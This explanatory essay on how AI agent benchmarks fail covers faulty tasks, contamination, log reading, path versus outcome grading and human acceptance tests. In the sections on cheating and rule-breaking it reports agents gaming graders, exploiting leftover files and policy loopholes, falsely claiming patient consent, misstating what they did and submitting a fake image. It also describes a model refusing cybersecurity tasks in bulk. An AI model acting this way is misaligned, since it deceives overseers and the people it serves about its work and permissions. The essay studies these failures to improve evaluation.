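OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to avoid such problems. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of those 500 were still faulty.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a closer look at 138 of the 500 tasks. These were the ones that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. They judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks faulty:

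- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the code that the task didn't require. In one case they imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the bug report. A working repair that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra behaviour. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
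- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI chose to audit tasks that o3 had trouble solving, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The true share could be higher, because this selection would miss most tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

The second problem was *contamination*, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for the username bug, including the line numbers, from the task's ID alone.

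Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. One task's tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 had memorized from the project's release notes that a later version introduced it. A model that hadn't memorized this could write a sound fix and still fail, so passing depended partly on having seen the answer.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited Pro and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents reviewed them, and a researcher, who made the final decisions, judged 200 to be broken. Engineers who reviewed the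 same tasks judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 in the public part |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| Faulty tasks | About 82, or at least 16% of all tasks | 200 to 249, or 27% to 34% of all tasks |
| OpenAI's position | No longer reports scores | Has withdrawn its recommendation |

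If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model's 80.3% pass rate means it passed some of them, since failing them all would have capped its score at 70%. Their tests may have been too weak, or the model may have guessed the missing requirement or seen the solution, so even a high score on a faulty benchmark is hard to interpret.

Both benchmarks remain available. The research group Epoch AI still runs SWE-bench Verified but labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI advises developers to examine results on Pro carefully and hopes that experienced programmers will write new benchmarks for testing models. The tests in both benchmarks came from public projects, where programmers had written them to check one particular repair rather than to recognise every correct one.

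### Bad work that passes

A check that covers too little causes the opposite error. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers most often named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the figure from the review by AI agents was 4.1%. An incomplete repair could pass these tests. Brand and Denain add that SWE-bench Verified runs only the tests in the files that the human repair changed, so a repair that breaks something elsewhere in the software can still count as a success. Even correct code may not be good enough for a project's maintainers to accept.

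Comparing databases is unreliable when the right outcome is no change. If a customer asks for a refund after the deadline, the correct final database is identical to the original, so an agent that crashes at the first message passes, just like one that politely explains the policy. τ-bench had this kind of flaw at one time and counted empty responses as successes.

Sometimes an agent can find or guess the answer from its environment without doing the task. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) re-examined CORE-Bench's 45 hardest tasks and found 20 that an agent could solve without reproducing the paper it was given. In one, the agent had to name the blue line in a chart, and it could guess the answer because the plotting software always uses its colours in the same order. In another, it could get the answer by counting the rows of a data file that came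 with the code. Fifteen tasks, including four of those 20, contained errors such as a wrong answer key or a dead link. In total, 31 of the 45 tasks needed repair or removal.

Nadgir and colleagues accepted some shortcuts. They left a task unchanged if an agent ran only the part of the code it needed for the answer, but they removed or edited tasks where the answer was available before the agent had run anything. Whether a pass counts as false therefore depends on the skill the test is supposed to measure.

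Agents also look for answers on purpose. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes two forms of cheating. In *solution contamination*, the agent finds information it wouldn't have in the real situation, such as an online solution or a later version of the code. In *grader gaming*, the agent satisfies the grader without doing the task, for example by writing code that returns the exact values the tests expect. CAISI searched its own records in late 2025 and found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most benchmarks, but unsuccessful attempts were much more common.

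How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, rates for 20 models ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%.

Evaluators can close many of these gaps. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human fix and cuts off network access. Graders can also restore the original test files before running them, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. Each run should start from a clean environment. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the code history left over from its earlier attempts. These precautions cover only the tricks someone has already thought of.

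### What a failure doesn't explain

Suppose the shop's check shows that no refund arrived. The agent may have misread the policy, the payment tool may have been out of order, or the simulated customer may have given the wrong order number. Each problem needs a different fix, but the check gives the same result for all three.

Nadgir and colleagues sorted 56 failures on their corrected version of CORE-Bench by cause. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both the OpenCode and CORE-Agent harnesses, but the main causes of failure differed between the two. With OpenCode, 19 of 20 failures occurred because the agent ran out of time while trying one fix after another, couldn't install the necessary software or gave up. With CORE-Agent, 14 of 26 occurred because the agent calculated the wrong quantity. An OpenCode user should probably start by examining how the agent installs software, and a CORE-Agent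 user by examining how it reads the question.

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at 13 airline tasks in τ-bench where the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, the chance of succeeding five times in a row, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. A database comparison counts an improper refund and a forgotten one as the same failure. The improper refund could be far more expensive for an airline, especially once customers learn that they can get one by arguing.

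### Reading the logs

The trajectory contains much of the missing information. Evaluators usually call the stored trajectory a *log*, and they can use it to check the outcome score and to grade the agent's path.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes one such check. The institute gave nine models ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks, producing 6,390 transcripts. In every task, the agent had to break into a system or analyse a program to find a secret string and then submit it, which made the outcome check simple and hard to fool.

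The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts by hand, then measured the length of all the transcripts and counted the types of message and tool call. About 30% of one model's transcripts were some 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually entered the refusal in the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The outcome check had correctly recorded these attempts as failures, but they didn't show whether the model could do the tasks.

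Other models gave up less openly. After some initial work, they stopped using their tools and declared the task impossible, asked for help or gave the user instructions. The exact rates are uncertain because the institute measured this only on a small selection of tasks, using a language model whose labels it assumed were accurate. The evidence for the refusals is much firmer because a simple text search also found them.

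Kirgis and colleagues used logs to test τ-bench itself. They started with airline tasks that agents almost never solved, and those that better agents failed more often than weaker ones did. Two language models read the logs together with the policy and the answer key, and judged whether a failed run should have passed. The researchers then checked every task by hand.

They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. An agent that obeyed the policy failed. Eight tasks had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. In one of these, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

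When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply an average of only 1.6% on the removed tasks, so the agents had practically no chance of reliably solving half the benchmark.

The exact number of faulty tasks is a matter of judgement. A team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 12 that the researchers considered sound, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 9 that they considered sound. Both models missed very few faulty tasks, so they were useful for finding candidates, but deleting everything they flagged would have removed good tasks too.

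Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to log reading. One is that a well-designed benchmark wouldn't need it. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut, and the audits of SWE-bench Verified and CORE-Bench support them, since people had carefully reviewed both benchmarks. Another objection is that only results matter in the real world, so a clever shortcut is still a success. But a benchmark is supposed to predict later performance, and an agent that copied the answer from a leftover file won't find such a file in its next job.

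The third objection is that log reading relies on LLM judges and therefore has the same problems as the tests it is meant to check. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the method is imperfect, but argue that recognising a specific behaviour in a finished log is much easier than carrying out the task. They recommend comparing the judge's labels with human ones on logs that were not used to write the judge's instructions, and counting how often a behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs separately. If agents cheat mostly in runs that fail anyway, the cheating barely inflates the score.

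A team with little time can start with the tasks that no agent passes. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the cause is usually a broken task rather than an incapable agent. The team should also read some successful runs, because reading only the failures will never reveal a false pass.

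## Whether the path matters when the result is right

Evaluators can use logs to identify undeserved passes, where the agent copied the answer or the test was too weak. A pass is harder to judge when the check worked and the final database is correct, but the agent broke a rule along the way. Evaluators disagree about whether to count such a run as a success.

### The argument for grading only results

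The argument for ignoring the path has three premises:

1. The value of a run lies in the state it leaves. The customer with the cracked kettle wants her $38 and doesn't care about the order of the tool calls.
2. A well-made check captures that state.
3. Checks on the path punish agents for valid alternatives.

If all three are true, grading the path adds nothing except false failures.

Anthropic bases its preference for grading results on the third premise. Agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated, so it is "often better to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took".

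The word "often" matters because Anthropic's own sketch of a refund evaluation requires an identity check whatever the database shows. Anthropic also recommends partial credit. In its example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Neither agent issues the refund, so the extra credit can only be for the path.

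### The flight that the agent wasn't supposed to change

Anthropic's best-known example of an unanticipated approach comes from a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed in τ²-Bench. A simulated customer wants to move a basic-economy flight. The airline's policy forbids changes to these flights, and the benchmark's expected answer is a refusal. But the policy also lets any passenger change cabin, and lets passengers in higher cabins change flights, so the model upgraded the customer first and then moved the flight.

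Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution insightful and legitimate, but adds that in other contexts a clever way around a restriction could count as reward hacking, in which a model games its rules or objectives in unintended ways.

Anthropic is more cautious in the system card, a longer technical report on the model. It describes a second loophole, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one, and says the behaviour followed the letter of the policy rather than its spirit. The model stopped using the loopholes when the policy explicitly ruled out every route to a change. Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks for the loopholes and other faults. This raised Opus 4.5's score from 70.1% to 87.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 70.0% to 77.4%, widening the gap between them from 0.1 to 10.4 points.

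The case supports results-only grading less than it first appears to, because τ²-Bench rejected the solution by checking the result, not the path. Any fault was in the answer key, which accepted only a refusal. Whether that was a fault depends on what the airline wanted. If it sells basic economy cheaply because customers can't change their plans, a changed flight is the result it wanted to prevent.

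Even the claim that the solution was legitimate depends on the path. According to the system card, the model could move the customer back to a cheaper cabin after changing the flight. Apart from the payment records, the result would then be the same as if the agent had made the forbidden change directly. Someone who accepts only the first method is therefore judging the steps the agent took.

### Two identical refunds

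Suppose the refund agent handles the kettle case twice. In one run, it compares the nine days since delivery with the 30-day limit and pays $38. In the other, it pays $38 without checking whether the customer qualifies. The two databases are identical. (Mohammadi's planted faults included runs like the second one.) If the value of a run lies only in the state it leaves, both runs are equally good. There are three different reasons to disagree:

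- *Luck.* The second run was right only because this customer happened to qualify, and the next one may not.
- *Duty.* An agent owes people certain things whatever the result, such as getting consent, staying within its authority and telling the truth.
- *Burden.* The agent may have reached the right result slowly, expensively or by asking the customer for her order number three times.

A skipped eligibility check is mainly a matter of luck. This customer lost nothing by it, so the worry is about other cases.

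### How many cases it takes to expose luck

People who favour grading only results argue that a broad enough set of tasks will expose an agent that succeeds by luck, because if skipping the check is harmful, it will lead to wrong refunds in other cases. They are right in principle, but exposing the problem can take a lot of tasks.

Let e be the share of refund requests that are ineligible and s the share of runs in which the agent skips the check. Assume that the agent skips it equally often for eligible and ineligible customers, and always pays when it does. A randomly chosen case then ends in a wrong refund with probability e · s. The number of cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong refund is

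n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e · s),

which is roughly 3 / (e · s) when wrong refunds are rare.

| Ineligible requests | Cases needed if the agent always skips the check | Cases needed if it skips the check in one run in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 149 |
| 5% | 59 | 598 |
| 2% | 149 | 1,497 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 5,990 |

A trajectory grader that looks for the check itself needs one run to catch the agent that always skips it, and 29 runs for a 95% chance of catching the other agent. These run counts don't depend on the share of requests that are ineligible.

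Measuring an improvement takes even more runs. If 2% of requests are ineligible and the agent skips the check in one run in ten, 0.2% of cases end in a wrong refund. If a developer halved that rate, they would need about 23,500 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

But the developer can choose test cases deliberately instead of at random. Anthropic recommends balancing cases where a behaviour should occur with cases where it shouldn't. If half the test customers are ineligible, 59 cases are enough to catch the agent that skips the check in one run in ten. For a condition the developer already knows about, this makes grading results almost as efficient as grading the path.

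It is hard for a set of tasks to cover every way a customer can be ineligible for a refund. The deadline may have passed, the order may belong to someone else, or an employee may have already paid it. Trajectory rules can miss cases too, and they can also raise false alarms. If an agent skips the eligibility check only when the answer is obvious from the order, a rule requiring the check would flag it, but outcome tests would correctly show no wrong refunds.

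Some risks leave almost no trace in the final state. *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on non-fungible tokens, blockchain records of who owns a digital item. An owner can approve someone else to transfer a token and later revoke the approval, but that person could take the token in the meantime. A grader that checked only the final state missed 239 of the 254 runs in which an approval was temporary. The final state would show the danger only if the task included a thief who acted before the agent revoked the approval.

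In the benchmark's main test, however, final-state grading was reliable. It missed 63 failures in 3,195 runs by 15 models, or about 2% of runs.

### Consent and authority

Grading outcomes on more tasks doesn't answer the objection from duty. If an agent shares a patient's records without permission, it has wronged the patient even if everything turns out well.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) measures how often agents do this. Its 47 simulated cases are based on the work of patient advocates, who help people get care that a doctor has recommended. To get someone a walker, for example, the agent must find out which insurer pays, get a prescription and order from a supplier. Many of these actions also need the patient's permission. Code checks permission and evidence each time the agent acts, so the grade doesn't depend on an LLM judge.

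Fourteen models attempted each case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those, or 28%. The share rose from 11% in easy cases to 45% in hard ones.

Consent was involved in 82% of permission incidents. In one case, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter allowed the agent to contact his primary care office. The agent then booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and member number, and claimed that he had consented to this too. Sixteen runs of this case reached all the required outcomes, and every one included a false authorisation on a consent form.

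Running the same tasks again doesn't expose these breaches either. When a model broke a permission rule in a case, it did so in at least two of the three runs 68% of the time. In seven hard cases, agents reached the required outcomes 52 times and broke at least one rule each time. An agent that consistently acts without consent could therefore still have a high pass^k based on outcomes.

The agents don't seem to have broken rules to save effort. When a model succeeded at the same case in both a valid and an invalid run, the invalid run was six steps longer on average. Not knowing the rules doesn't fully explain the breaches either. Agents opened a guide to consent in 76% of runs. Permission incidents still occurred in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of the others.

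Counting rule-breaking also changes how models compare. Claude Opus 5 reached all outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but each did so without breaking a rule in 52.5% of its runs.

The cases come from a single advocacy platform, and Vasudevan and colleagues have no figures for how often human advocates break the same rules. A language model translates the agent's requests into actions that the code can check. The researchers didn't measure its accuracy on these runs, so some reported breaches may be translation errors, and some real breaches may have gone undetected.

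### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for rule-breaking in ordinary customer service. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, separates what an agent reads, what it changes and what it tells the user. It then compares these with one another and with the company's policy, using four tests of integrity:

| Test | What has to agree | How the refund agent could fail |
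|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions and the policy | It refunds a kettle delivered 40 days ago |
| Policy faithfulness | The agent's statements about the policy and the policy itself | It promises the money within two days |
| Execution consistency | What the agent says it did and what it did | It says it has sent the refund but never calls the refund tool |
| Data faithfulness | The facts the agent states and the data it received | It tells the customer the kettle cost $83 |

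Two more tests check whether the agent respected the user's explicit wishes and whether it answered every direct question. Each test gives 1 or 0, and the researchers multiply all six results by the benchmark's own success score, so a single violation turns a success into a failure. They call the result *gated* success. A run that passes the benchmark but fails any of the six tests is a corrupt success.

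Cao and colleagues applied the method to τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. Three models attempted each task four times, and GPT-5 judged each run, given the policy, the correct solution and the complete record of the run.

| Tasks | Model | Success | Gated success | Successes judged corrupt | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
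| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt by this measure. Even GPT-5 completed only 24% of the retail tasks without a violation in all four attempts. The gate also changed the ranking in retail, where Mistral was seven points ahead of Kimi on ordinary success but eleven points behind on gated success.

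The airline runs include examples of all three objections:

- *Luck.* A customer wanted to cancel a ticket that didn't qualify for cancellation. Mistral offered to cancel it anyway, but the conversation ended before it did. The database was unchanged, as the answer key required, so the run passed.
- *Duty.* Mistral told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69. He agreed, and it charged his gift card $209. In another run, GPT-5 saw that a customer had regular membership but described her as a Gold member in its note to a human employee, who might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.
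- *Burden.* Kimi spent 16 turns of a conversation discussing the wrong booking before the customer corrected it.

The burden on the customer is a matter of degree, unlike a false statement, so it is easier to report as a number than to use as a reason to fail a run. In retail, customers wrote an average of 7.05 messages to Mistral and 5.23 to Kimi. GPT-5 had the highest success rate but took about 124 seconds per task, compared with 29 for each of the other two. Someone who cares only about results can accept these measures, because the customer's lost time is a result of the run.

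### How reliable the 27% to 78% is

An LLM judge supplied the labels, so Cao and colleagues checked for false alarms by reading all 131 airline runs that it had labelled as corrupt successes. They confirmed about 95% of them. False alarms don't explain the result, because removing them still leaves roughly 25% of GPT-5's airline successes corrupt, 35% of Kimi's and 75% of Mistral's.

These checks don't measure how many violations the judge missed, so the true shares could be higher. The reviewers also started from the violations the judge had flagged, which may have made them more likely to agree. GPT-5 graded its own runs, and if it graded them too leniently, part of its lead over the other two models comes from the grading.

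A bigger problem is that the gate treats every violation as equally serious. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect τ²-Bench scores and found many minor breaches. In 128 of 140 runs by Claude, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. Elsewhere, an agent correctly added $248 and $259 without using the required calculator. Few people would consider these breaches as serious as charging $209 instead of $69. The share of corrupt successes depends heavily on which rules count, and Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future.

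The benchmark also has faults. In one airline task, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered the simulated customer a new booking for $186. The customer accepted, but her message also contained the signal that ends the conversation, so the agent could not make the booking. The run passed because the database was unchanged. If the agent had made the booking, which the policy allowed, the run would have failed.

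Kirgis and colleagues' audit of the airline tasks points to another source of corrupt successes. When the answer key contradicts the policy, an agent can pass only by breaking the policy. Sierra, the company behind Yao and colleagues' benchmark, has since corrected many tasks in a new release, τ³-Bench. Repeating the experiment on the corrected tasks would show how many of the corrupt successes came from errors in the old ones.

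The gap varies greatly between studies. Runs that broke rules but still produced correct results made up 16% to 52% of all runs in Cao and colleagues' experiment, 13% in BABA-Bench and 2% in NFTBench. The two lower figures come from coded rules rather than an LLM judge, but the tasks and models also differed, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the judge. The 27% to 78% is best read as an estimate for three models under one strict set of rules, not a general rate for agents.

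### Counting the record as part of the result

One compromise is to keep grading outcomes but define them more broadly. An outcome could include the agent's permissions, calls and messages as well as the final database, so a charge without consent would count as a bad outcome.

Some recent tests work this way. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) calculates every verdict from the final databases, the log of tool calls and the agent's messages. If an agent says it did something but the log contains no matching call, code records a false claim. If the agent tries to write to an app it has no access to, the attempt counts even if the app refuses it and nothing changes.

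*HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests whether agents follow long instructions, grades only the final state of the files and services, but 232 of its 824 checks are for things the agent should not have done. A task fails if any check fails. This catches a forbidden action that leaves a trace, such as an unwanted file, but not one that the agent reverses before it finishes.

If the outcome includes the complete log, an outcome grader and a trajectory grader read the same record. One may call a missing identity check a bad path and the other a bad outcome, but both would fail the run, so they differ only in terminology.

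People can still reasonably disagree about which rules to enforce. Prescribing a whole sequence of calls can punish agents for taking a different valid path, but a single rule, such as an identity check before every refund, mostly avoids this problem. Even with a wider definition of the outcome, someone still has to decide whether breaking a rule is serious enough to fail the run.

A complete log can also fail to show whether the refund agent checked the 30-day limit. The agent may compare nine days with the limit without calling a tool, and the database wouldn't record the comparison either. A trajectory grader then can't tell whether the agent checked the limit or was right by luck. The shop would learn more by testing the agent on customers whose 30 days have passed and seeing whether it refunds them.

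## Whether someone would accept or pay for the work

An agent can leave the right database, break no rule and still produce work that nobody wants. The kettle refund might be correct, for example, and the reply so curt that the shop's support manager would rewrite it. To catch this, evaluators ask people to judge finished work as an employer or client would. The answers estimate business impact without waiting for the business to change. There are three common measures:

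- *Acceptance:* would the person responsible use the work as it stands?
- *Preference:* would an expert rate it at least as good as a professional's version of the same work?
- *Price:* what would someone have paid for it?

Preference and acceptance can differ. A manager may prefer her best employee's reply and still be happy to send the agent's. She may also prefer the agent's reply to a bad one but send neither. Prices are usually hypothetical, because nobody pays the agent. Researchers instead look up what a person charged or earns for the job.

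### Code that passes the tests but not the review

In software, researchers can directly compare whether work passes an outcome check with whether people would accept it. Open-source projects have maintainers, programmers who decide whether to add a proposed change, or patch, to the official code. In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests.

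Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. The agents used five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

Reviewers differ, so a rejection may reflect the reviewer's taste more than the patch's quality. To measure this, METR included 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted has an adjusted rate of 50%.

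After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 35 points without it. Together, the two gaps imply that agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjusted gap of 24 points is imprecise because it rests on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found one where a valid patch had failed. OpenAI's audit found many tests that reject valid patches among the benchmark's harder tasks, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

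The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for a rejection:

- The patch didn't fix the problem, although it passed the tests.
- It fixed the problem but broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

These reasons show differences between the models that the acceptance rate doesn't. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of Anthropic's models.

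METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the patch. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The review was artificial too, because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks and might have recognised some of the human patches. METR also told the maintainers not to reject a patch for lacking new tests, which favoured the agents.

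The study doesn't cover any model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its percentages may not apply to today's agents. It also doesn't establish whether the gap between acceptance and the automated score is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

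### The Remote Labor Index

The human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can complete whole commissions. Its 240 projects came mostly from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

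The agent receives the client's brief and any files that came with it. Three evaluators then decide by majority whether its work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's does and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. This standard is stricter than acceptance alone because the work must also match the freelancer's.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. Their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed, but almost everything failed, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time.

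Manus, the best agent in October 2025, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six had cost $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 that all the projects had cost, so Manus succeeded mainly on cheaper work. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had an automation rate of 2.1%, but Grok's successes were worth $858 and Claude's $1,280.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best published result has risen quickly since then.

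| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, published the middle two figures in an update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. When it released Fable 5.2, Anthropic published the last figure, along with results of about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

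The harness improved along with the models. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, the new harness added a second agent that played a demanding client. This agent opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent them back until it approved the work or the money ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other models $50, so Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%, reflects a larger budget as well as any difference in ability.

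The organisers also tested whether AI judges could replace the human evaluators. The judges ranked the models roughly correctly but overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about 2.5. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of its 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have noticed.

A rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that an agent could take over 41.3% of freelance work. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see results, as in search-engine optimisation. The evaluators aren't the clients, and in the original study they spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project.

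Even among the projects the rate covers, a client can't use it to predict which ones will succeed. Someone who gives such an agent ten projects can expect about four good results, but has to check all ten to find them. The rate also counts a near miss and an empty file equally as failures. To measure partial progress, Mazeika and colleagues had evaluators compare agents and judge which had come closer to finishing the job.

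They also estimate how much agents could reduce the cost of the whole set of projects, a measure they call *autoflation*:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, cheapest successful AI cost) / Σ human cost.

If no agent succeeds, the formula uses the human cost and leaves out the money spent on failed attempts. A client who spends $150 on an agent that fails and then hires a freelancer for $200 has paid $350, but the formula counts only $200. It also omits the cost of checking the work.

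### GDPval's blinded comparisons

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, measures preference. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and accounting. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied the finished product, such as a report, spreadsheet or presentation.

For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled versions of the work. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's version beats or ties with the professional's. The blinding was imperfect because models' outputs have recognisable features and Grok's sometimes included its name.

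The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI's September announcement of a newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists other tests of professional work but no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs a variant of GDPval that rates models against each other. Claude Opus 4.8 led in June with 1,890 points, but these ratings don't show how often a model matches a professional.

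GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval is far higher than its 6.3% automation rate on the Remote Labor Index. The kind of work probably explains much of the difference. GDPval's tasks took professionals about seven hours on average and mostly call for documents, while many of the index's projects call for video, 3D models or working games. GDPval's requests also state what the expert wants and where to find the information. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

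Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. The researchers showed a sample of GPT-5's losing work to further experts, who called about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. In another 23% of cases, they thought the model's version was better than the professional's. The remaining half or so was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. A win rate therefore underestimates how much of the work someone could use. It also hides the worst failures, because it counts a catastrophic failure as one loss, the same as work that was only slightly weaker. About 3% of the losing work was catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis.

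The 23% also shows how much experts differ. In the main experiment, two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, so a difference of a few points between models may depend on who judged the work.

### An employer's standard

A company can avoid the problem of imaginary clients by grading agents on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded agents on Epoch AI tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards they expect of staff. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65% of the points.

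*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models, including the successors to those two, met the standard for an Epoch employee. Epoch is one small research group and can't represent employers in general, but its staff know exactly what they need from each task. The results also show that a model can earn most of the points without doing acceptable work.

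### Turning scores into dollars

That difference matters when researchers convert scores into money. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, reruns GDPval's tasks with an AI judge. It credits a system with a task's full dollar value if the system's work beats or ties with the expert's, and with nothing if it loses. Three AI judges agreed with each other on only 72% to 77% of verdicts, so the choice of judge could change which tasks a system gets credit for.

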